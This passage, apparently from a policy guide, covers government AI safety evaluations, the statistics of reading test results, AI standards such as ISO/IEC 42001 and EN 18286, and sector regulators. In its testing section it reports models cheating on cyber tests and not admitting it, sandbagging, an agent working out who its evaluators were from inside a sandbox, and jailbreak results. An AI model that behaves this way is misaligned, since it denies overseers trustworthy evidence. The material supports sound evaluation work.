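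Singapore led a larger exercise in 2025, in which testers gave more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two models whose weights anyone can download. The testers used ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm.

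The teams also had a language model judge each answer and people who knew the language check its judgments. The people sometimes disagreed with the model, and its reliability varied with the language. This matters to developers because automatic marking is cheap and most large tests rely on it. A good safety score in Telugu, for example, may be partly the result of the judge model's errors in marking Telugu answers.

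The third exercise, also in 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led tests on cyberattacks. Agents are harder to compare than chatbots because the results depend on which tools they have, how many attempts they get and when the tester stops them. The participants mainly wanted to improve their methods, so the results are not a sound basis for ranking the models.

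### Whether one institute accepts another's results

The network does not require its members to accept one another's results. Product regulators in different countries sometimes agree to recognize certificates from each other's laboratories. The AI institutes issue no certificates and set no common pass mark, so a developer evaluated in the UK has no equivalent certificate to present in the EU or the US.

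Governments have not treated a foreign test as enough, either. UK AISI tested Fable 5 before its launch, but the US Commerce Department still restricted the model three days after the launch. In September the White House wanted American tests to come first, even though a close ally with a larger institute was ready to start. A developer can give British findings to the EU AI Office as evidence that it has assessed a model's risks, but the Office decides how much weight to give them and can still demand its own evaluation.

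Shared methods would reduce the duplication even without formal acceptance. If two institutes agreed on prompts, tools and marking rules, the second could repeat a sample of the first one's tests and spend its remaining time on risks nobody had examined. UK AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Until governments adopt such standards, a developer should keep a full record of how each institute ran its tests, including the exact version of the model and which safeguards were on.

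## How a model is tested and how to read the result

An AI evaluation starts with a harm that officials worry about and usually ends with a number, such as the share of tasks a model completed. To get that number, testers choose the tasks, the version of the model, the tools it can use and how to mark its work. Each choice can change the result, so a score means little to a reader who doesn't know what the testers chose.

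### Choosing the harm and a way to measure it

Testers first have to define the harm precisely. "Cyber risk" is too vague to test, but "an attacker with little training uses the model to take over a company's network" specifies the attacker, the kind of help and the outcome. Nobody can measure that directly without attacking a company, so testers choose a proxy, a safer task that needs similar skills. Government evaluators and researchers mostly use four kinds of test.

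| Method | What testers measure | What a high figure supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Share of correct answers | The model has the knowledge | Whether a person could use the answers |
| Simulated network | Steps or whole attacks completed | The model can carry out a long attack by itself | Whether it would get past active defenders |
| Human uplift trial | Success of people with the model compared with people without it | The model makes people more capable | Effects of newer models, or on people unlike the participants |
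| Safeguard test | How often, or how quickly, testers get forbidden help | The safeguards have a weakness | How many other weaknesses there are |

Testers can easily rerun a question set on every new model, while a trial with people can take months. Results from question sets are therefore more common and more recent, but they are less direct evidence of the harm a model could cause.

### Getting the right version and bringing out its abilities

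Testers need a version of a model without safeguards to measure the most it can do, and the version on sale to measure what a customer could get from it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares a Chinese model with American models whose system-level safeguards the testers had switched off. The American scores are therefore for versions the public can't use.

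One product name can also cover several checkpoints, which are copies of a model that developers save as they train it. UK AISI tested a checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, then received a newer one that was better at cyberattacks, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* If a developer releases a later checkpoint than the one the government tested, the published result may understate what the product can do.

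Testers then work on elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. They improve the prompts, provide tools and build a scaffold, the software that lets a model plan, act and try again over many steps. They also decide how many tokens the model can use. In one set of cyber tests, UK AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare new models with old ones, and it acknowledges that this limit understates what the newest models can do. In tests on its simulated networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens, and the best models were still improving at that limit.

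Weak elicitation matters most when the result is reassuring. A model that completes an attack with poor tools is clearly capable of it, but a model that fails with them might succeed for a more patient attacker. A developer that wants its model to look safe therefore has little reason to elicit well, which is one argument for having outsiders run the test.

### What ten attempts at a simulated attack can show

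UK AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May the institute reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

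It is tempting to conclude that the newer checkpoint was twice as good as the older one. But ten attempts are a small sample, and luck can easily add or remove a few successes. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate which true success rates are reasonably consistent with such a sample. If *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

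[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% Wilson interval is (0.3 + 0.192 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it is about 31% to 83%. The two ranges overlap widely, from about 31% to 60%.

The difference between two results can be statistically significant even when their ranges overlap, so it is better to compare the results directly. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives about a 37% chance of a gap at least this large if the checkpoints were equally good. The two results therefore do not establish a difference. UK AISI would have needed about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have a good chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%.

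The newer checkpoint may still be better. It was also the first model to complete the institute's second network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. But the evidence doesn't support a claim that its ability doubled.

A run of failures is also easy to misread. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could be as high as about 26%. At that rate, ten failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.26)^10 is about 0.05. A model with a true rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts about one time in three, but someone who ran it 50 times would almost certainly succeed at least once, if each attempt had the same independent chance of success.

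In its joint test, Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished "The Last Ones" once in 10 attempts. The best models in earlier tests had managed 6 and 7. One success in 10 is consistent with a true success rate of about 2% to 40%, so the finishing rates alone are weak evidence of how far behind Kimi K3 is. Average progress is more informative because it also includes failed attempts. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached 28.5.

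A second test supported the same ranking. UK AISI and CAISI gave the models 41 known flaws in browser software and measured how far they got in exploiting them. Kimi K3 never gained full control over what the attacked program runs, the most serious result, while the strongest models did so on 20 flaws on average. The evaluators called their assessment preliminary because Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. A model that uses many tokens for each step may also have reached the token limit before showing everything it could do.

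The simulation starts after the attacker has got into the network, contains a deliberate route to the end, and has no defenders. The model also faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. For these reasons, even a perfect score would not mean that a model could break into a well-run bank, and UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems.

Failures also need careful interpretation. In April, Mythos Preview couldn't complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that come before the equipment, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

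### Marking the work and reading the transcripts

Some tests are easy to mark. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model has to find a hidden string of characters, and a computer can check whether it has the right one. A human expert or another language model has to judge long written answers, and model judges are not always reliable.

A correct answer does not always mean the model did the task. It may have searched the internet for a solution or attacked the software that marks the test. Testers find this out by reading the transcript, the record of what the model wrote and did. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model the institute checked tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests, although none was told to. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 tried in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at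 7.8%.

Those rates are minimum estimates because UK AISI used another AI system to look for cheating, and that system misses some cases. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than weaker ones, so the institute thinks training methods may have a large influence.

Testers can't rely on models to report their own cheating. When testers asked models that had cheated about their conduct, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often didn't mention the cheating in the reasoning they wrote while working. UK AISI's staff therefore read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and they say that, to the best of their knowledge, successful cheating hasn't inflated any of these results.

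Transcripts can also show that a test was faulty. One model in UK AISI's study cheated persistently on a task that had no solution because the testers had set it up wrongly. A score of zero on that task would have reflected the testers' mistake.

Cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. Checking for problems like this takes time, and UK AISI warns that pressure to work fast could make proper checks difficult. A developer that hands over a model a few days before launch will probably get a less reliable result than one that allows several weeks.

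A model may also recognise that it is being tested. It might then behave better than it would with a real user, or deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In April 2026 UK AISI described an agent that it had placed in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, after taking steps to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Testers therefore can't assume that a model is unaware of being tested, although this case doesn't prove that models change their behaviour during official tests.

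#### Tests that reached real systems

In summer 2026, some evaluations, including one at UK AISI, affected real systems outside the test environment. The agents in UK AISI's test had internet access, and the institute's investigation found no evidence of real-world harm, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

The institute has since started building tighter network controls into its cyber tests, and its staff must now justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test, and extra checks that a model can solve each task in the intended way. Real attackers have internet access, so a more restricted test may be less realistic. Scores from before and after these changes may not be fully comparable.

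### Comparing a model with people

A model's score is easier to interpret when readers can compare it with a human score. On DualChem, Scale AI's chemistry test, the best model scored about 67% and the average was about 50%. With 600 questions, the margin of error for one model is about four percentage points, so the gap between the best and the average is real. But FedScoop's account gives no score for human chemists, so readers can't tell whether 67% is what a student or an expert would score.

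Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the team wanted to learn how much uplift a model could give a novice. A question set can't measure that by itself, because it records only the models' answers. DualChem may be more informative about refusals. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern.

To compare models with people, UK AISI estimates how long an expert would need for each of its shorter cyber tasks, then calculates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months for the best models since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend.

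The institute acknowledges weaknesses in this measure. It timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests can't show how much more it could do.

#### A laboratory trial with novices

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a model and compare them with people who don't have one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. Active Site, a non-governmental research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the trial between June and August 2025.

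The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use the leading language models of the time, without the filters that block dangerous requests. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They got safety training but no instructions for the tasks. The judges did not know which group each participant was in.

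The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. The difference was not significant.

The models may still have helped. So few people finished that the study would probably not have detected even a real doubling of the success rate. The 95% range for the ratio between the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large drop and a large improvement.

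Other results from the trial lean towards a modest benefit. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Combining the evidence from all five tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned, but it does make a very large effect from those models unlikely.

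Written tests had suggested that models could do more. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that models outperformed PhD-level experts at writing laboratory procedures and solving laboratory problems. But a novice has to ask the right question, notice when an answer is wrong and do the work by hand. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

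The trial's main limitation now is its age. Developers had released stronger models by the time the results came out in February 2026, and have released more since. The trial is good evidence that a model can score highly on biology questions without making a novice competent in a laboratory, but it is a poor guide to what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

### Comparing Chinese and American models

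When testers have no human score, they often compare a model with other models. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and was about eight months behind the best American models.

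To combine the nine results, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It assumes that each model has one level of ability and each task one level of difficulty, and that:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. A computer finds the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the results, and CAISI converts ability into points like those in chess ratings. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1,260, each give or take 28. On this scale, if DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI looks at when American models reached a similar level. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

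According to DeepSeek's own figures, its model was level with American models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of this disagreement. On three mathematics benchmarks, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, slightly better than Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

One possible reason is that V4 Pro's training data contained the public questions or close copies of them. Another is that developers report the tests on which their model does well. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, to avoid making a similar choice itself. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

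#### Criticisms of the eight-month figure

The method has weaknesses that affect the headline figure. CAISI gives each of the five fields equal weight, but in the results for V4 Pro, cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each. DeepSeek was far behind on both, so these two tests strongly influence its total. CAISI also estimated the cybersecurity score from only part of the test. The margin of 28 points doesn't account for how a different choice of fields or weights could have changed the result.

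In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) objects more broadly that a single number for the gap between models hides which abilities they have. He was writing about open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed ones. He published the piece shortly before CAISI's report, but his objection applies to the report too. A company that wants help with mathematics would find almost no gap between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6, while one that wants help with programming might find a large one.

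Other measurements give smaller gaps. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. In cybersecurity, UK AISI found that a gap of six to ten months in 2025 had narrowed to four to seven months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), however, describes CAISI's result as a growing gap. These findings don't directly contradict each other, because Epoch compares open models with closed ones, CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, and UK AISI's figures cover only cybersecurity. "Eight months" is best read as one reasonable estimate.

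Some readers will also suspect CAISI of bias, given its role in America's competition with China. The V4 Pro report is some evidence against a simple bias. It found DeepSeek's model cheaper to use than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in NIST's 2025 release an American model had cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best. CAISI could have left out the newer comparison if it only wanted to flatter American companies.

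#### NIST's platform for hidden test data

Private tests are hard to trust because outsiders can't check the questions. NIST is trying to reduce this problem with a neutral platform, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, which a NIST division other than CAISI launched in July 2026. An organisation with unpublished data can supply a dataset and a task, and a developer can submit a model. NIST runs the model on the data without giving the developer a copy, so nobody can train on the questions, according to NIST (2026).

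Participation is voluntary, and the platform is still very small. NIST (2026) reports in its road map that the platform started with three tests and results from one model. In all three tests, models analyse images, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The tests measure how well a model does a job, so a good score would not show that it is safe. NIST plans to expand to hundreds of tests and to publish a ranking in which every score has a measure of uncertainty. It also warns that naming a product does not mean it endorses the product.

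### Testing the safeguards

A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get help that the model should refuse. The simplest metric is the share of harmful requests that succeed. When CAISI used a common jailbreak in its 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

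Gaps that large are hard to explain by chance. However, the figures cover only the attacks that CAISI tried, and an attacker can try others. In February 2026 UK AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. Amazon's researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards after government testers and private firms had spent weeks examining them. A low success rate is therefore useful evidence that safeguards resist known methods, but it doesn't rule out a new method that works.

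Testers can get a broader picture by involving more attackers, because hundreds of outsiders may think of tricks that a small government team would miss. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on research with UK AISI, the security company Gray Swan and several AI developers. The research used data from a public contest to find new attacks on AI agents. Recording how long an expert needed to break a safeguard is also useful, because a defence that takes weeks to defeat will stop many more people than one that takes an hour.

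A safeguard test is weaker evidence about misuse when the model is open, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further and may be able to remove its refusals. One alternative is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. UK AISI examined this approach for biological models in October 2026 and found that it worked, but that further training might undo the effect.

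### Questions to ask about a published result

Good reports give readers enough detail to judge a result for themselves. When US AISI (2024), as CAISI was then called, published its joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model, it explained how it had built the agents, how often it had repeated tasks, how it had reviewed transcripts and how it had calculated uncertainty. These questions help with a full report of that kind or with a developer's brief announcement:

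- Which harm did the testers have in mind, and how close is the task to it?
- Which version did they test, were its safeguards on, and is it the version now on sale?
- What tools, computing budget and time did they have?
- How many attempts or questions produced the figure, and what range of true values does that allow?
- Could the model have seen the questions in training?
- Did people read the transcripts, and what did they do about cheating?
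- What is the score compared with: experts, novices with only the internet, or another model?
- Who chose which results to publish?

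## Which standards to follow and what a certificate shows

Some AI standards describe how to test a model, but most that developers encounter describe how a company should manage its work. Following them is usually voluntary, though a customer may require one, and in the EU following certain standards makes it easier to prove compliance with the AI Act. The best-known certificate, for the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, is evidence that a company has a process for managing AI, but it doesn't show how any model performed in a test.

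### Who writes standards and what makes them binding

In the United States, NIST writes its own guidance. It publishes a draft, invites comments and decides what to change, without a vote by outside members. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI, where experts write drafts and national standards bodies vote on them. Europe has a similar joint committee, JTC 21, which the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, set up in 2021. Experts join it through their national bodies.

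A harmonised standard for the AI Act starts with a request from the European Commission. JTC 21 writes a draft and sends it out for public enquiry, where national bodies and other interested groups can comment. The members normally hold a formal vote before publication. The Commission then checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Only one AI Act standard, EN 18286, has completed this process. CEN and CENELEC released the draft on 30 October 2025, according to the law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. The policy database Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October, nearly three and a half years after the Commission's first request.

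Voluntary standards can become binding in several ways. A law can require one or, like the AI Act, give a legal advantage to companies that follow it. A supplier can promise in a contract to follow a standard, and the customer then has a claim if the supplier doesn't. Public buyers can make a standard a condition of bidding, so a company that wants a particular government contract could have to follow a NIST document that is otherwise voluntary.

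### What the main documents require

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" means setting policies and deciding who is responsible. "Map" means working out where a system will be used and whom it could harm, "measure" means testing and tracking those risks, and "manage" means deciding which to deal with first and how. In July 2024 NIST added a companion document on generative AI, as reported in Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). Because the framework sets no pass mark, it suits almost any organisation, but two companies can both claim to follow it while doing very different amounts of testing.

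NIST's AI 800 series deals more directly with frontier developers' concerns. AI 800-1 covers deliberate misuse, such as using a model to help make a weapon. TrustThink's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as guidance mainly for the company that first develops a model, covering the process from identifying threats through testing and release to monitoring and disclosure. Comments on the second public draft, dated January 2025, closed that March. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no later step or final version. AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft, covers how to choose, run and report automated benchmark tests of language models. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST, the NSA and CISA also issued voluntary practices in October 2026 for handling incidents during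 training and evaluation.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines a company uses to control its AI work. The company must decide which activities the system covers, assess risks and effects on people, check its own performance and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify leaving any of them out. The standard doesn't specify how much help a model would have to give with a cyberattack to be too dangerous to release.

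EN 18286 also covers management, but only for meeting Article 17 of the AI Act. That article requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system, with procedures for design, testing, data, incident reporting and contact with authorities. Under the Act, high-risk systems are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, such as software for hiring or law enforcement. EN 18286 turns the duties in Article 17 into requirements that a company can put into practice and an auditor can check.

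The European Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 of the AI Act and rejected it. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, it explained that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in their idea of risk and in their overall objective. ISO's usual definition of risk includes uncertainty about a company's own goals, such as releasing a product on time or protecting its reputation. The AI Act defines risk as the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore manage its business risks well and still neglect harm to the job applicants its software rejects.

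| Document | Subject | Status | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Managing AI risks in any organisation | Version 1.0, January 2023 | None by itself |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Misuse of powerful models | Second public draft, January 2025 | None |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests | Draft, January 2026 | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management systems | Published December 2023 | None by itself |
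| EN 18286 | Quality management for high-risk AI systems | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 | Presumption of conformity with Article 17 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, public enquiry from May 2026 | None yet |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, publication planned for January 2027 | None yet |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging (automatic record-keeping) | Draft, publication planned for May 2027 | None yet |

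The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO and IEC write the standard but don't certify anyone. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, whose auditors read its procedures, interview staff and check a sample of records. An accreditation body, such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States or UKAS in Britain, checks that the certifier is competent and impartial. This check matters because the company pays its certifier and could switch to a more lenient one. Without accreditation, a buyer has no independent assurance that the certifier did the job properly.

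Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman Compliance, a certifier accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Anthropic said its management system included policies for responsible development, transparency measures, assigned responsibility for oversight, and testing and monitoring of models.

To audit Anthropic's testing of Claude, for example, an auditor would look for a written procedure, find out who is responsible for it and ask for records showing that staff followed it. The auditor would not try to jailbreak Claude or decide whether its score on a biology test was acceptable. If the procedure required a review before each release, the auditor could confirm that the reviews took place but would not repeat them.

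Anthropic released Fable 5 about 17 months after announcing the certificate, and researchers at Amazon got past some of the model's safeguards within days. A well-managed company can still release a model with a flaw, so this doesn't contradict the certificate. There would have been better reason to doubt the certificate if Anthropic had had no process for receiving the researchers' report, judging its severity and fixing the problem.

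Readers of such a certificate should check its scope, which lists the activities it covers, because a company may certify one product or office and leave out the rest. The date also matters because these certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit each year. ISO and IEC published specific rules for certifiers of AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42006, only in July 2025, so earlier certificates, such as Anthropic's, predate the final rules.

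Certificates are still useful to business customers. A bank that buys access to a model can't easily audit the developer, and it would be wasteful for hundreds of banks to ask the same questions. A management system also covers models that the developer hasn't built yet, whereas a test result may be out of date after the next update. But a bank that wants to know whether a model resists attacks needs test results as well.

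### What the presumption of conformity changes

If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the European Commission has cited in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission says this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, which have to disprove compliance. The provider's legal duties stay the same, and it can meet them in another way.

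Suppose a company that follows EN 18286 sells software that ranks job applicants. If an authority doubts that the company's quality management system satisfies Article 17, the authority has to show where it fails. If the authority suspects that the software ranks women lower than equally qualified men, EN 18286 helps the company much less, because the presumption covers only Article 17. No cited standard yet covers the Act's rules on data quality and accuracy, in Articles 10 and 15, so the company has to supply its own evidence.

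The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's update of 2 December, describes EN 18286 as the first harmonised standard for the Act, so most of those areas have none. If the European Parliament or a member state objects to a cited standard, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation, which limits or ends the presumption.

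These standards are for high-risk systems. The Code of Practice, not these standards, covers the duties of general-purpose model providers. A frontier developer therefore needs EN 18286 only if it also provides a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool built on its own model.

### What happens while the standards are late

The standards were due by August 2025 but slipped to 2026, as the standards specialist Adam Leon Smith noted at the time. The delay was one reason the Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or, for regulated products, August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that lawmakers chose fixed dates. The rules will apply even if the standards aren't ready, so companies shouldn't count on another extension.

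In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took exceptional steps to speed up the work. They asked for a small group of experts already involved to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if the public enquiry went well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), if a standard skips the vote, JTC 21 will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. A company that adopts a first edition may therefore soon have to change its procedures to correct problems already raised in the enquiry.

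The aim was to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. iTeh Standards' catalogue lists planned publication dates of 12 January 2027 for the cybersecurity draft (*prEN 18282*) and 30 May 2027 for the logging draft (*prEN 18229-1*). EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation. If the logging standard took as long after publication, the Commission would cite it around the beginning of September 2027. Providers would then have three months to adapt before the rules applied to them, or less if the Commission asked for changes.

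Late standards are a particular problem for biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces. Under Article 43, a provider of such a system can do its own conformity assessment if it has applied harmonised standards that cover the requirements. If those standards don't exist and the Commission has issued no substitute, the provider must go to a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Providers of most other high-risk systems in the December 2027 group can still assess themselves without the standards, though they lose the presumption of conformity.

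Article 41 lets the Commission write the substitute itself by adopting "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. It might issue guidance to fill the gap, which would help companies interpret the law but wouldn't give them the presumption. Until the final standards appear, a provider can work from the drafts and organize its evidence by the Act's articles, so that it doesn't have to start again later.

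### The dispute over who writes the rules

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients and release meeting minutes. The Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates poor administration in EU bodies, opened an inquiry that September.

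The Commission defends industry's central role. Turning a legal duty into a technical specification takes people who know how AI systems work, and many of those people work for the companies that build the systems. Companies are also the main users of the standards and would probably ignore one they couldn't apply. The Commission adds that small businesses, consumers, trade unions and environmental groups have representatives following the work. The small-business organisation leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which is some evidence that large technology firms don't completely control the process.

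The evidence on who takes part is poor, however. The Commission has no official figures and cites a questionnaire that JTC 21 sent out in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. But an independent consultant may have a technology company as a client, and the committee's membership list doesn't give professional affiliations. A count of members also doesn't show who does the drafting. Large firms can pay staff to attend meetings for years, while the Commission's evaluation found that long procedures and the cost of taking part were major difficulties for the other groups.

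CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, and under their code of conduct participants may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. The Commission argues that releasing drafts and working papers would harm the two bodies' commercial interests. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that the public interest requires access to standards that are part of EU law. In the Commission's view, this ruling doesn't cover drafts, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal.

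The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, has since pressed for more openness. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced her request to the Commission on 27 November. There is a good case for publishing at least the experts' affiliations. This would reveal no confidential text and would let outsiders check the claim that large companies dominate. Some experts might speak less freely, but they are helping to write rules that can decide who has to prove what in a legal dispute.

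Critics also worry that the requirements will be vague. The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together. Its checklist calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. That is difficult for standards that apply to every sector, because an acceptable error rate for a system that marks exams may be far too high for one that controls a power grid. A standard can require the provider to choose a suitable rate and justify it, but a careless provider may choose one that is too high. More detailed standards for individual sectors would help, though JTC 21 is already late with the general ones.

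Speed makes both problems worse. A small drafting group can settle a text faster than a large committee, but fewer people see the choices while they are still easy to change. Outsiders can object during the public enquiry, but this is less valuable if their comments have to wait for the next edition. Because the December 2027 date is fixed, the shortcut is defensible as long as JTC 21 produces that next edition quickly.

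### Choosing by market and purpose

A developer that releases a frontier model only in the United States does not have to follow any general federal standard. The AI Risk Management Framework is a reasonable starting point for organising the work, and AI 800-1, even as a draft, is more useful for deciding how to handle dangerous capabilities. CAISI wrote AI 800-1 when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, so reading the draft also gives a developer some idea of how the government's testers think about misuse.

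For a general-purpose model in the EU, the provider should start with the Code of Practice. For a high-risk system there, the provider should adopt EN 18286 now and follow the drafts on risk management, logging and cybersecurity. The UK has no AI statute, so the demands of customers and sector regulators will usually determine which standards a developer follows.

ISO/IEC 42001 makes most sense for a company that sells to large businesses in several countries, because buyers in each country can recognise the same certificate. A small developer whose customers haven't asked for a certificate may do better to spend the money on testing. A company that already holds the certificate can reuse many of its records for EN 18286, but it should check them against each duty in Article 17, starting with how it assesses harm to people outside the company.

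## Which sector regulator applies to a product

A company that builds a frontier model into a medical, automotive or financial product also has to satisfy that sector's regulators. They examine the finished product and what people use it for, while CAISI, UK AISI and the EU AI Office examine the model, mainly for dangers such as cyberattacks that could arise in many settings. Many sector regulators had legal powers long before AI, so a developer may have to undergo their tests even though it can decline CAISI's.

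A model can pass the general tests and still make a bad product. A finding that it gives no useful help to someone making a chemical weapon is no evidence that it would recognise an older patient's stomach pain as a possible heart attack. Conversely, a model that is alarmingly good at hacking may be excellent at sorting patients. The product also has parts that general evaluators never saw, such as its maker's instructions to the model, the records the model can search and the screen on which a nurse reads its advice. For this reason, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects manufacturers to evaluate the finished device rather than the foundation model (the general model underneath), according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

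### Four American regimes

| Regime | Trigger | Evidence | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
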